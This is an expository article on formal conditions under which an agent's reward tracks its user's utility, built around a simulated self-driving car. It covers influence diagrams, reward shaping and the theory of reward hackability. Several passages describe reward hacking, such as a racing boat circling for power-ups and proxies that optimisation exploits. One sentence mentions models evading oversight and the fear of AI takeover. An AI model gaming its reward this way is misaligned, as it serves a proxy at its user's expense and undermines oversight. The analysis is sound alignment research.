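# Formal conditions under which an AI agent's decisions track its user's utility

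## The user's utility, the agent's reward and the gap between them

User-agent value alignment is the study of when an artificial agent, pursuing its own objective, makes the choices its user would prefer. The user judges outcomes by things such as safety, comfort or arriving on time. The agent maximises a number that its designers defined in terms it can sense, and those terms rarely cover everything the user cares about. Daniel Shapiro and Ross Shachter stated the central formal condition for alignment in 2001 and 2002. It is a conditional independence condition, which requires roughly that the agent affect the user only through quantities that also count in its own objective.

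*Adaptive Interfaces for Value-Driven Agents* (Shapiro and Gervasio, 2003) describes a simulated car that shares a three-lane motorway loop with several hundred other vehicles. Its sensors provide its target speed, the presence and relative speed of cars in the six positions around it, the distance to the nearest cars in front and behind, and whether a lane change is safe. It has six actions: speed up by two miles per hour, slow down by two, cruise, move left, move right, or brake in an emergency. A passenger in this car might want to arrive on time and stay calm on the way, but the car has no sensor that detects whether the passenger is calm.

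*Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (Van Elburg, Gkentsidis et al., 2025) reports that a camera pointed at the passenger's face did poorly at detecting discomfort. Thirty-two people rode in a moving simulator that took a corner and then stopped at a stop sign, in a calm or a more dynamic style, sometimes with a pedestrian crossing. They reported their comfort throughout by turning a knob. Of the 24 faces that could be analysed, 15 showed no detectable reaction to the critical event. Eight of the other nine showed a happy expression, and fear was never dominant. A neural network that used the vehicle's motion and the rider's skin conductance matched the reported ratings much better, but measuring skin conductance requires electrodes on the fingers. The car in this example can use only its gaps, its speeds and its own motion.

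### Utility and reward

A utility function, U, gives each outcome a number such that the user prefers options with a higher expected value of that number. In standard theory, U is a record of one person's preferences. As Vassend (2026) notes in *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, it is unique only up to a positive affine transformation, which means that multiplying every number by the same positive constant and adding another constant to all of them leaves the preferences unchanged.

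Suppose a lorry ahead is travelling ten miles an hour below the car's target speed. The car can slow down behind it or change lanes into a tight gap. The passenger rates a calm, punctual ride at 100, a calm but late one at 80, a frightening but punctual one at 30 and a frightening, late one at 0. Slowing down makes the ride late, but the passenger stays calm with probability 0.95, so its expected utility is 0.95 × 80 + 0.05 × 0 = 76. Changing lanes keeps the ride on time, but the passenger stays calm with probability only 0.6, so its expected utility is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 30 = 72, and the passenger would rather slow down.

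The agent maximises the expected value of its reward function, R. Shapiro and Gervasio trained several simulated drivers with the same skills and different rewards, among them an "airport driver" whose reward falls as its speed departs from the target. With that reward the car changes lanes, because slowing down would put it ten miles an hour off its target speed and changing lanes would cause no deviation. If the gap had been wide, with a 0.9 chance of calm, the lane change would have been worth 93 to the passenger, and the same reward would have led to the action the passenger prefers. A reward can therefore lead to the user's preferred action in some situations but not others, so a useful condition of agreement has to cover every situation the agent may meet.

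A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action for each possible observation. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy from rewards, which it usually receives at every time step. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) define the "return" of a drive as the sum of its rewards, and score a policy by the expected return over the drives it produces. They match return to what utility theory calls utility. This is harmless as notation, but their own review gives little reason to assume that the sum of rewards measures what people want from a drive. They applied eight simple checks to published driving rewards from 19 papers, and most of the rewards, often all of them, failed the tests in the first three. Thirteen of the papers rewarded or penalised ways of driving instead of outcomes. One penalised lane changes, which discourages a car from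 moving away from an erratic driver. Knox and colleagues include passenger experience among the things that a driving utility should cover, along with progress, collisions, fuel and wear on the vehicle.

It is safer to keep the user's utility U and the agent's reward R separate and give their inputs different letters. Y stands for the features that U depends on, here calm and punctuality. X stands for the features that R depends on, here deviation from target speed and perhaps jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. O is what the agent observes before it acts, and D is what it then does. A problem frame is the set of variables someone uses to describe the situation, the choices and the outcomes. The passenger's frame contains "that lorry is too close" and "I feel sick", while the car's contains a distance in metres and a relative velocity.

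After observing o, the agent picks the action d with the highest expected reward, E[R(X) | o, d]. A user who knew only o and could choose only from the agent's actions would pick the d with the highest expected utility, E[U(Y) | o, d]. The question is when the agent and this user would pick the same action.

### Reading an influence diagram

The answer depends on how the agent's action affects the things the user cares about, which is usually drawn as an influence diagram. The founding paper is Howard and Matheson's *Influence Diagrams* (1984), reprinted in the journal *Decision Analysis* in 2005. An influence diagram is a graph without cycles. It has separate kinds of nodes for uncertain quantities, decisions and utility, and its arrows show what depends on what. Everitt, Carey and colleagues explain in *Agent Incentives* (2021) that an arrow into a decision marks information the agent has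 when it chooses. They read the other arrows as causes, which the older literature did not always do, and the driving example follows them.

Leaving punctuality out, the car and its passenger give this small diagram:

- traffic → gap → decision → jerk → calm → U
- traffic → calm

Heavy traffic both shrinks the gap ahead of the car and makes the passenger nervous. The car senses the gap and acts, and its action affects the amount of jerk, which disturbs the passenger.

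Two quantities are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, learning either gives no further information about the other. In symbols, A is independent of B given C when Pr(A | B, C) = Pr(A | C). Shachter (2013), in *Bayes-Ball*, calls this "irrelevance". Whether a quantity is irrelevant depends on what one already knows. Howard and Matheson give the example of a sum c = a + b where a is known and b is not. Arithmetically, c depends on both numbers, but only learning b would give new information about c.

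We can read much of this from the arrows. Knowing the middle variable of a chain blocks the path between its ends. In the chain decision → jerk → calm, leaving traffic aside for now, if the decision affects calm only through jerk, an engineer who already knows how much jerk there was learns nothing more about the passenger's calm from hearing which action caused it.

In the common-cause structure, gap ← traffic → calm, traffic affects both the gap and the passenger's calm. Suppose, leaving aside the car's own driving, that traffic is heavy half the time. The gap is small with probability 0.8 in heavy traffic and 0.2 in light traffic, while the passenger is calm with probability 0.5 in heavy traffic and 0.9 in light traffic, whatever the gap. If the gap is small, traffic is heavy with probability 0.8, and the chance of calm is 0.58. If the gap is wide, the chance of calm is 0.82. The gap therefore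 predicts calm without affecting it. Once the engineer knows that traffic is heavy, the chance of calm is 0.5 at either gap, so knowing a common cause also blocks the path.

When the pieces are combined, knowing jerk is no longer enough to make the decision uninformative about calm, because a second path runs backwards from the decision to the gap, from the gap to traffic, and from traffic to calm. If the car braked, the gap was probably small, which suggests heavy traffic and therefore a nervous passenger. Knowing the gap as well closes that path, so decision and calm are independent given both jerk and gap.

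The rule is reversed for a node where two arrows meet, such as calm, which has arrows from both jerk and traffic. Such a node blocks the path until someone learns its value or the value of something it affects. For example, an engineer who learns that the passenger was frightened, and then that the braking was gentle, will start to suspect heavy traffic.

Smith (1989), in *Influence Diagrams for Statistical Modelling*, made reading independences from a graph rigorous, and Shachter gave an algorithm for it that runs in time proportional to the size of the graph. An independence that follows from the arrows holds for any probabilities that fit the graph. Other independences can hold only because the probabilities have particular values. In Shachter's example, a player wins a prize if two fair coins match. Seeing one coin doesn't change the probability of winning, even though the two coins together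 determine the outcome. This independence disappears if the coins are biased.

Leaving an arrow out of the diagram is also an assumption about the world, and it can be false. In van Elburg and colleagues' simulator, the vehicle moved in the same way with and without the pedestrian, apart from the time it stood waiting. The pedestrian made no difference to comfort under the calm driving style but doubled the loss of comfort under the dynamic style. Jerk cannot explain that increase, since it was the same with and without the pedestrian. Driving style probably also affects calm through how close the car seems to come to hitting someone, and the dynamic style did leave less time to a collision before the car stopped. If the diagram includes that route, conditioning on jerk and gap no longer makes decision and calm independent.

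### Why the user's utility cannot simply be copied

The difference between R and U can't be removed by simply giving the car a copy of the passenger's U, because U takes calm as an input and the car has no variable for calm. The car would have the formula for U but could not calculate its value.

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, studied a closely related problem, in which an agent replaces its model of the world but its goal is still defined in terms of the old model. An agent that models the world with classical physics might have the goal of holding a region at some temperature, specified through the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model, perhaps with no atoms in it, the goal no longer refers to anything definite. De Blanc's remedy is a map φ from states of the new model to probabilities over states of the old one, which lets the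 agent evaluate new states using its old goal. In a toy case, the agent wants to stand at the right end of a corridor of four positions, and then discovers that there are five. The best map that de Blanc's program found in ten runs sends each end to the matching end and splits the middle position about evenly between two old ones, so the goal is preserved. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says that it is not computationally tractable for large models. It also depends on the program being able to compare the two models, which predict the same sensor readings, whereas the car cannot inspect the passenger's frame in that way.

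The passenger also cannot write out all their preferences in the car's terms. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) starts from the observation that there would be no misalignment if people could express all their preferences to a robot. They cannot, because they care about too many attributes of the world to list.

Engineers use a surrogate feature, something the agent can sense that stands in for something the user cares about. For calm, the usual surrogates are acceleration and jerk. *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections* (2025) adds a penalty for each to the reward, citing a strong linear correlation between jerk and how people perceive the ride. Rothenhäusler, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort by Construction*, prefer hard limits on the car's actions, because a penalty only trades comfort against progress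 and never rules out a violation. They found that without limits, learned policies avoided collisions through abrupt last-second manoeuvres that no occupant would accept. Their method kept violations of the comfort limits below 1%. This is a real improvement in controlling jerk, but calm is a different variable. A comfort score based only on acceleration and jerk would rate the rides with and without van Elburg's pedestrian the same.

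### Where the question came from

Economists have long studied how a person, whom they call the principal, delegates to someone with other aims. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) gives the standard picture: a company sets incentives such as wages so that an employee acts in the company's interest. The analogy with AI is still in use, though its vocabulary has changed. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, draws on the same economics but uses "structural" to refer to governance, meaning whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what trade-offs. Shapiro uses the word for a pattern of dependence of the kind an influence diagram shows.

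An artificial agent and its user, unlike a company and its employee, often cannot discuss the job in shared terms. Schoppers and Shapiro (1998) addressed this difficulty in *Designing embedded agents to optimize end-user objectives*. They observed that a controller can make only the distinctions its perception supports, while end users want to judge it by safety, opportunity and throughput. Their method computes how the user's long-run average objective responds to the state changes the agent influences, and designers use that gradient to improve the agent step by step. Shapiro's 2001 Stanford thesis, *Value-Driven Agents*, which named the alignment conditions, went further and sought a guarantee that designers could have before deploying the agent.

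In *User-agent value alignment*, published in AAAI's *Safe Learning Agents*, Shapiro and Shachter (2002) study the principal-agent problem without assuming that the two parties share a problem frame. The principal is a user, and the agent is a piece of technology with few percepts and few actions. They claim that trust between such different parties has necessary conditions, and they give a constructive proof that these conditions can always be created, which includes a procedure for creating them. They also claim that several further distinctions let the user rank agents by how well they can be expected to behave.

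## Choosing what agreement between agent and user must mean

A car and its passenger can agree in several senses. They might score every outcome alike, they might only pick the same actions, or the passenger might do better with the car than without it. Shapiro and Gervasio chose agreement on actions, and call an agent functionally aligned when it always chooses the action its user would prefer. From this they derive the advance guarantee sought in Shapiro's thesis, that the agent will do everything it can to maximise the user's utility. They call this guarantee "be all you can be".

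Criteria for agreement between agent and user vary in strength. Which one a designer needs depends on how uncertain the outcomes are, how much is known about the environment and how well the agent optimises its reward.

| Criterion | When it is enough |
|---|---|
| R is a positive multiple of U plus a constant | In any environment, if agent and user hold the same beliefs |
| R ranks outcomes as U does | Every action has a certain outcome |
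| R ranks policies as U does | The designers know the environment but not how good a policy the agent will find |
| R and U have the same best policy | The designers know the environment and the agent finds the best policy |
| Regret stays below a bound | The user can tolerate a loss of that size |
| The user does better than without the agent | The only alternative is to go without |

These conditions are only roughly in order of strength. When outcomes are uncertain, an agent and user who rank them the same way can still have different best policies. A perfectly aligned self-driving car can also leave its passenger worse off than if the passenger had driven, because the passenger may see the road better than the car does.

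### Why ranking outcomes alike fails under risk

Suppose the passenger is going to the airport, with three possible outcomes: missing the flight, catching it after a run through the terminal, and catching it with time to spare. The passenger's utilities are 0, 6 and 10. The car's rewards for the same outcomes are 0, 1 and 10, so the car and the passenger rank the outcomes in the same order.

The main road is slow and always leads to the run. The short cut is clear half the time, and the passenger then arrives with time to spare. The other half of the time it is blocked, and the passenger misses the flight. The short cut is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5 on either scale, while the main road is worth 6 on the passenger's scale and 1 on the car's. The car therefore takes the short cut, although the passenger prefers the main road.

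The passenger and the car also disagree at other odds. If the short cut is clear with probability p, it is worth 10p to both of them. The passenger prefers it when p is above 0.6 and the car prefers it when p is above 0.1, so they disagree at every probability in between. Each threshold is the position of the middle outcome between the worst and the best, as a fraction of the whole range. A positive affine transformation doesn't change that fraction. For example, doubling the passenger's numbers and adding 3 gives 3, 15 and 23, and 15 is still six tenths of the way up. Any other change to the middle value moves the threshold and creates gambles on which the two disagree, which is why the first criterion in the table is so demanding. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) cites von Neumann and Morgenstern's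 general result that only positive affine changes preserve a person's preferences over all gambles.

A shared ranking does settle some risky choices. If a second short cut has the same two possible outcomes as the first but is clear 70% of the time instead of 50%, everyone who ranks the outcomes this way prefers the second, whatever utilities they assign to the outcomes.

The gap between a ranking and a utility also matters when learning a reward by asking users to compare outcomes. Error-free answers about outcomes that involve no chance reveal only their order. Answers with errors can reveal more if the errors follow a known pattern. In the usual model, the chance of choosing the better option rises with the difference in utility, following a logistic function. If the model halves the difference before applying that function, a passenger with utilities 0, 6 and 10 picks the run over the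 missed flight about 95% of the time, while one with utilities 0, 1 and 10 does so about 62% of the time. The error rate therefore indicates how large the difference in utility is. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues warn that this inference depends heavily on the exact form of the errors and on having unlimited data.

### Changing a reward without changing the best policy

On a real drive the agent makes many decisions in a row. The standard model is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent observes the state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. The best policy has the highest expected sum of discounted rewards.

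Designers often add rewards for progress because an agent rewarded only on reaching its goal learns slowly. These extra rewards can draw the agent away from the goal. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites a boat-racing game in which the boat went round in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add to the reward for moving from s to s′ the term

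F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose γ = 0.9 and a drive takes two steps. The start has potential 2, a junction has potential 5, a side street has potential 1 and the destination has potential 0. Going by the junction adds 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5 on the first step and 0 − 5 = −5 on the second, which the discount reduces to −4.5, for a total of −2. Going by the side street adds −1.1 and then −1, discounted to −0.9, which also totals −2. The potential of each place along the way is added once and subtracted once at the same discount, so it cancels. Only the potential of the start remains, and it is subtracted from the return of every policy.

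The car cannot raise its total bonus by driving in a loop. As *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, single moves around a loop may still earn a positive bonus, but the discounted total is the same for every policy. This cancellation can fail at the end of a drive. Suppose the car could also end the drive by pulling over early, and that state had potential 5. A two-step drive ending there would gain 0.81 × 5 = 4.05 over one that reached the destination, which could well change the best policy. Setting the potential to zero wherever a drive can end removes the problem.

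Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. If a bonus does not have this form, it makes the best policy worse for at least one combination of environment and original reward, though not necessarily for all. *Robusta* (2021) restates the theorem in full. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reviews later attempts to loosen the form, which have had mixed results. Letting the potential change over time keeps the guarantee. A 2015 method converted any bonus into a potential that also depends on the action, but Behboudian and colleagues showed in 2022 that the conversion can change the best policy.

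In a single known environment, many more changes to the rewards leave the best policy unchanged. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues describe all of them. Each change gives every state a new value, which can be any number, and sets the rewards so that the originally best actions attain exactly that value and every other action falls short by any amount.

Requiring R and U to agree only on the best policy leaves R free to misrank the others. Suppose three policies are worth 10, 9 and 0 to the user and receive rewards of 10, 1 and 9. The first policy is best by both measures, but if training stops at the policy with the second-highest reward, the user gets the one worth 0. Reinforcement learning often stops short of the best policy, so it is prudent to require that R order all the policies as U does.

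*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) cites a result by Skalse and Abate that two rewards meet this stronger requirement, ordering all policies alike in a given environment, if and only if one can be turned into the other by three kinds of change: potential-based shaping, multiplication by a positive constant, and moving reward between the possible results of an action without changing its expected reward. As an example of the third, suppose a merge in the simulator goes smoothly or abruptly with equal probability. Rewards of 4 and 6 for the two results have the same average as rewards of 0 and 10, so switching between them doesn't change any policy's expected reward. On a road where merges go smoothly nine times in ten, the averages become 4.2 and 1, and the two rewards can disagree about whether to merge. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove that if the training data cannot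 distinguish rewards that differ only by such a switch, the learned reward could take any value for actions whose results have different probabilities after deployment.

### When no change of policy can help the proxy and hurt the user

Instead of an identical ordering, a designer might require only that improving the agent by its own reward never makes things worse for the user, even if the reward omits some distinctions the user makes. Skalse and colleagues formalized this condition in their paper on reward hacking. They call two reward functions hackable if some change of policy raises the expected return under one and lowers it under the other, and unhackable otherwise.

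Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The user values each clean room at 1. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or does not. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores the attic alone above the bedroom and kitchen together, which the user values twice as much. Rounding the values can also make a proxy hackable. If the true values are 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives each room 1 is safe. But if the kitchen's true value is 3, the same proxy scores the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, while the user prefers the kitchen.

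The proxy that ignores the kitchen, which seemed safe before, is hackable if the robot can randomise. Cleaning the attic with probability one half earns 0.5 under this proxy and is worth 0.5 to the user. Cleaning only the kitchen earns nothing under the proxy but is worth 1 to the user.

This is an instance of their main theorem. Suppose the available policies include some policy together with every slight variation of its action probabilities. Then, for any two unhackable rewards, either both order all the policies identically or one gives every policy the same return. On such a set, in any environment, no proxy is at once simpler than the true reward, informative and safe.

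The airport example shows why. Suppose missing the flight, the run and the time to spare are the results of three policies, and the agent chooses at random at the outset which policy to follow. Mixing the best and worst policies can give any value between 0 and 10, and each mixture is worth the same to the user and the agent. The middle policy is worth as much as a mixture with weight 0.6 on the best policy by the user's utility, and weight 0.1 by the agent's reward. The mixture halfway between these, with weight 0.35, is worth 3.5 to both. The middle policy is worth 6 to the user and 1 to the agent, so moving from it to this mixture helps the agent and hurts the user. Such conflicts are ruled out only if the two weights are equal for every policy, and then the two orderings are the same.

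Policies that choose afresh in each state, without an initial coin toss, need a geometric argument. A policy's expected return is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward times the expected discounted number of times the policy takes that action in that state. Return is therefore linear in these visit counts. If each policy is a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, each reward defines a single direction in which return rises fastest. When these directions differ for two rewards, some small step raises return under one reward and lowers it under the other. If every small variation is available, some policy lies at the end of that step.

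Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still applies when the policies are limited to those within any fixed margin of the best, or to those that are almost but not quite deterministic. It does not apply to finite sets of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds that for these sets, an informative proxy that is unhackable without being equivalent always exists unless the visit counts all lie on one line. Along a line, return can only rise, fall or stay level, so two informative rewards either agree completely or reverse each other.

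The same 2026 paper also considers agents with a mistaken model of the world. It holds the reward fixed and compares the agent's transition probabilities with the true ones. The agent's model is exploitable if the agent expects one policy to do better than another when it actually does worse. On large sets of policies this is again essentially unavoidable, and the conditions that make it avoidable for rewards on finite sets do not do so for models. All the criteria in the table compare U and R under the same probabilities, so an agent with exactly the right reward but the wrong beliefs can meet them and still choose badly.

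Hackability means that some change of policy would raise the proxy score and leave the user worse off. The theorem does not predict that training will find such a change. The definition also counts policies that score badly on the proxy and well for the user, which are much less worrying. Skalse and colleagues concede both points and call their definition arguably too strict. They also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who wrote plausible proxies by hand for nine settings and saw optimisation lead to hacking in five. The theorem does show that a designer cannot make a simplified reward safe for every policy an agent might learn, so the designer has to limit the policies, limit the optimisation or accept some loss.

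### Accepting some loss

Regret is the expected utility the user loses when the agent does not choose the best available option. In the earlier example of a slow lorry, slowing down was worth 76 to the passenger and changing lanes 72, so a car that changes lanes has a regret of 4. That figure means little alone because the utility scale is arbitrary. A useful bound compares regret with the range between the best and worst options, and shows the designer how much utility the user can lose from a given mismatch between R and U.

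Whether the user benefits from the agent also depends on the user's fallback. If driving themselves would be worth 70, the passenger gains 2 by using the car despite its regret, but if it would be worth 74, the passenger is better off without the car, with the same regret. A bound on regret therefore guarantees an improvement only when it is smaller than the gap in value between the car's best option and the fallback.

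*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a criterion of this kind, applying the definition of hacking to only two policies, the best one under the proxy and a reference policy. If the reference is the passenger's own driving, the car must not score better than that driving by its own reward while leaving the passenger worse off. Checking two policies is far easier than checking all of them. But a passenger who gains on average may still have good reason to overrule the car at particular moments, so meeting the criterion does not justify delegating every decision.

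Functional alignment is stricter than these tolerant criteria but weaker than a full match of utilities. It requires the best action after every observation, but doesn't restrict how the agent scores the actions it rejects. Every action that is best under R must also be best under U. It isn't enough for the user's favourite action to be among the best under R, because a reward that is the same for all actions meets that condition and guarantees nothing.

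### People without a single utility function

All of these criteria assume that the user has a utility function U. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that a reward or utility function may not capture even one person's values. People cannot always trade their values against each other, and they construct many of their preferences from reasons when they face a choice, instead of consulting a fixed ranking. Preferences also change with time and context.

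Incomplete preferences can't always be represented by assigning each option a single number. Suppose a passenger can't rank a calm, late ride against a frightening, punctual one. Adding a free coffee to the calm ride improves it for the passenger, who still can't rank it against the frightening one. If the original rides had been tied, the coffee would have broken the tie, so no assignment of single numbers to the three options can represent this passenger's preferences.

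Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* applies the point to decisions about whole populations. Philosophers have proved that certain widely shared intuitions about welfare and equality cannot all hold at once. Each intuition requires some state of the world to be at least as good as another, and together these requirements form a cycle that no consistent ranking can satisfy. Eckersley is concerned with systems that allocate medical resources, assess criminal risk or direct weapons. Eckersley considers self-driving cars a poor example because they will almost never predict a choice between lives that they could not have avoided earlier.

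A definition of agreement must also specify whose utility counts. The car's braking affects the passenger, the driver behind and the pedestrian at the kerb. LaCroix treats this as a separate source of misalignment, because a system can perform almost perfectly and transparently for one group at the expense of another.

One reply is to restrict the domain. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that learning a reward function suits narrow tasks in which people are willing to put their values on one scale. Choosing between lanes is plausibly such a task, since passengers do give up minutes for comfort, but running someone's household probably is not. For broad assistants, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would replace the user's preferences with standards appropriate to a good assistant's role, which the people affected should agree on.

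Eckersley instead proposes keeping the domain and replacing the single number with a partial order, which leaves some pairs of options unranked. To escape one of the circles, the order must leave at least two of the comparisons in that circle open. If only one were open, the others would settle it by transitivity and the contradiction would return.

A partial order can also support a criterion of agreement. For example, a passenger may be torn between two utility functions. Under the first, which uses the original numbers, slowing down behind the lorry beats changing lanes by 76 to 72. Under the second, a calm but late ride is worth 60 instead of 80, so slowing down drops to 57 and changing lanes wins. An agent that respects both functions may do either, but may not take any action that both functions rank below the same alternative. This criterion excludes plain mistakes, but it permits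 more actions as the passenger's uncertainty grows, and it does not settle which permitted action to choose. Eckersley lists waiting, asking a person, choosing at random and looking for a clearly better option, and finds none of them ideal. A car in moving traffic also has little time to wait or ask.

The best way to defend the formal conditions against this objection is to make them conditional on a stated U. An agent that meets the condition then chooses as someone with that U would choose. Whether U fairly states what the passenger wants, or what the passenger and the pedestrian should jointly accept, is a separate question, outside the scope of any theorem about U and R. The objection then no longer applies to the mathematics, but the conclusion is narrower. This reply is also compatible with Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' proposal, since a role's standards could supply U wherever they are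 definite enough to rank the options.

### Competing aims under one name

Outside this formal setting, "alignment" often means something else. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 172 papers and found that their definitions varied, were often shallow and were sometimes missing. *Position* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) argues that the disagreement is not only about words. It distinguishes an AI that reliably does the task its developers intend, one whose deployment does not worsen harmful social trends, and one that does not steer the world towards undesirable ends, the main fear being an AI takeover.

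Progress on one aim can set back another. Training a language model to make fewer false statements makes it more reliable and may reduce misinformation. But researchers worried about an AI takeover may object that a more capable model is also better able to evade oversight, unless the training includes specific countermeasures. Jha and colleagues accept that some work, such as filtering training data, serves several aims at once, but they deny that this is usual.

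User-agent alignment is closest to reliability, with the user's utility in place of the developers' intentions, and it can conflict with the social aim. For example, Shapiro and Gervasio simulated a "reckless driver" whose reward rose with near misses. That car might be functionally aligned with a passenger who enjoys near misses, but it would endanger other drivers. Shapiro and Gervasio dealt with this outside the reward. Their driving program fixes which actions are allowed in each situation, and the reward affects only the choice among them. The program makes the car apply an emergency brake when a collision is imminent, so the reckless car could seek out near misses but could not simply drive into the car in front.

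## Checking that the agent affects the user only through features it values

Functional alignment concerns every choice an agent will ever make, and nobody can inspect all of those choices before the agent starts work. Structural alignment is a condition that designers can check in advance, on a diagram, and it makes functional alignment achievable. Shapiro and Gervasio state this conditional independence condition in words only: the agent can affect the user's utility only through features that also count in its own reward. In the notation used so far, a reconstruction reads

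U ⟂ (D, O) | X,

where ⟂ means "is independent of". Once someone knows the reward features X, learning what the agent saw and did tells them nothing more about how well the user fared. If jolt is the only feature in X, two rides with the same jolt must be equally good for the passenger on average, whether the jolt came from braking or from a lane change, and whatever the sensors showed beforehand. An influence diagram gives a decision no probabilities until someone fixes a policy, so this has to hold for every action open to the agent after every observation.

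The expected utility of an action d after an observation o is an average over the features that might result:

E[U | o, d] = Σₓ Pr(x | o, d) · E[U | x, o, d].

Under structural alignment, the last term reduces to E[U | x], which depends only on x. The action then affects the user's expected utility only by changing the probability of each x. If the agent's reward equals E[U | x] and its beliefs about those probabilities are correct, it ranks its actions as the user would.

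### Why the observations belong in the condition

A weaker condition would require only that the decision D give no further information about the user's utility U once the features X and the observations O are both known: U ⟂ D | (X, O). Under this condition, the observations may carry information about the user's utility that the features lack, so a reward that depends only on X can fail.

Suppose the car has the destination in its navigation system. The passenger loses 5 points for every lane change. Each minute of delay loses them 1 point on an ordinary trip and 6 on a trip to the airport. The car can weave through traffic, with three lane changes and no delay, or stay in its lane and arrive five minutes late. The passenger loses 15 points on either trip if the car weaves. If it stays in its lane, they lose 5 on an ordinary trip and 30 on a trip to the airport.

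The weaker condition holds here, because lane changes, delay and destination together determine the passenger's loss, whichever action led to them. But a reward that depends only on lane changes and delay gives each of the two results the same value on both trips. The car therefore makes the same choice on both trips, and that choice is wrong on one of them. The reward must also depend on the destination.

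Including the observations among the reward features always turns the weaker condition into the full one, but the user must then assign a value to every combination of features and observations. Designers can sometimes avoid this. In the first driving diagram, heavy traffic narrowed the gap and made the passenger nervous. A reward that ignores the gap still leads to the right action if nervousness lowers the utility of every ride by the same amount, but it may not if jolts upset passengers more in heavy traffic.

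### Tracing the paths from the decision to the user

The check itself needs no probabilities, only a diagram:

1. Draw the agent's variables (O, D and X) and the user's (Y and U) in one diagram, together with any hidden variables that affect both.
2. List every path between D and U, whichever way its arrows point, and then every path between each observation and U.
3. See whether X closes each path. Any feature on the path closes it, except where two arrows meet: there the path is closed unless the variable at the meeting point, or something it affects, is in X.
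4. Treat any path that remains open as a bypass.

Suppose the reward depends only on the gap to the next car after the manoeuvre, the "gap left". The car decides after seeing an earlier gap, the "gap seen". The combined diagram is:

- traffic → gap seen → decision → gap left → sense of safety → U
- decision → jolt → calm → U
- gap seen → gap left
- traffic → calm

It contains six paths between the decision and U.

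| Path | With only the gap left in X |
|---|---|
| decision → gap left → safety → U | Closed at the gap left |
| decision → jolt → calm → U | Open |
| decision ← gap seen → gap left → safety → U | Closed at the gap left |
| decision ← gap seen ← traffic → calm → U | Open |
| decision → gap left ← gap seen ← traffic → calm → U | Open, because two arrows meet at the gap left |
| decision → jolt → calm ← traffic → gap seen → gap left → safety → U | Closed at calm and at the gap left |

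The jolt of braking affects the passenger without passing through the gap to the next car, so a car with this reward would brake hard to gain a metre of room, regardless of the jolt. The other two open paths run through traffic, which makes braking evidence that the passenger is nervous, as in the first driving diagram. Adding the jolt to X closes the first path, and adding the gap seen closes the other two. If only the jolt were added, the car would meet the weaker condition but not the full one.

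Listing paths by hand becomes impractical in a large diagram. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) describes a marking procedure for a related question, and it is easy to adapt. The adapted procedure marks the features in X and traces walks from U. Each walk goes backwards along the arrows without passing through a marked variable, and can turn forwards at any unmarked one. If a walk meets a marked variable while going forwards, it turns there and goes backwards again. If any such walk reaches the decision or an observation, the diagram does not guarantee structural alignment.

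### Adding a surrogate feature or removing an action

The designer can close the path through the jolt in two ways. One is to add a surrogate feature, such as an accelerometer's measurement of the jolt, between the decision and calm. Shapiro and Gervasio require surrogates for only a subset of the features that determine the user's utility. A subset is enough because the agent cannot affect some of those features. A passenger may be happier on a sunny day, but if the weather is unrelated to anything the car does or sees, no path from the decision or the observations runs through it.

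A surrogate's position in the diagram matters more than how closely it correlates with the variable it replaces. The passenger's facial expression lies downstream of calm, so even a camera that read faces far better than the one van Elburg and colleagues tried would leave the path decision → jolt → calm → U open. Two passengers with the same expression can differ in how calm they are, and the car's action still gives information about that difference. Such a reading can be very useful as an observation before the decision, but a reward feature has to carry the decision's whole effect. In the running example from Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, a system recommends calorie intake to improve a person's fitness. It cannot measure physical activity, so it uses a step count to help it choose.

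One surrogate may also cover only one of the ways the decision affects calm. If another is through how close the car seems to come to hitting someone, as van Elburg's pedestrian suggested, the designer needs a second surrogate, perhaps the time to impact.

Adding a feature can even open a path. Suppose half the roads are rough, and the accelerometer records a strong jolt if the car brakes firmly or the road is rough. A rough road also rattles the cabin, which lowers the passenger's utility by a further 10 points. After firm braking, a strong jolt gives no information about the road, so the expected loss from rattling is 5. After gentle braking, a strong jolt means the road is rough, so the expected loss is 10. The same jolt now goes with different expected utilities depending on the action, because the decision and the road both have arrows into the jolt, and conditioning on the jolt connects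 them. Adding a microphone's measurement of the rattling to X would close the new path.

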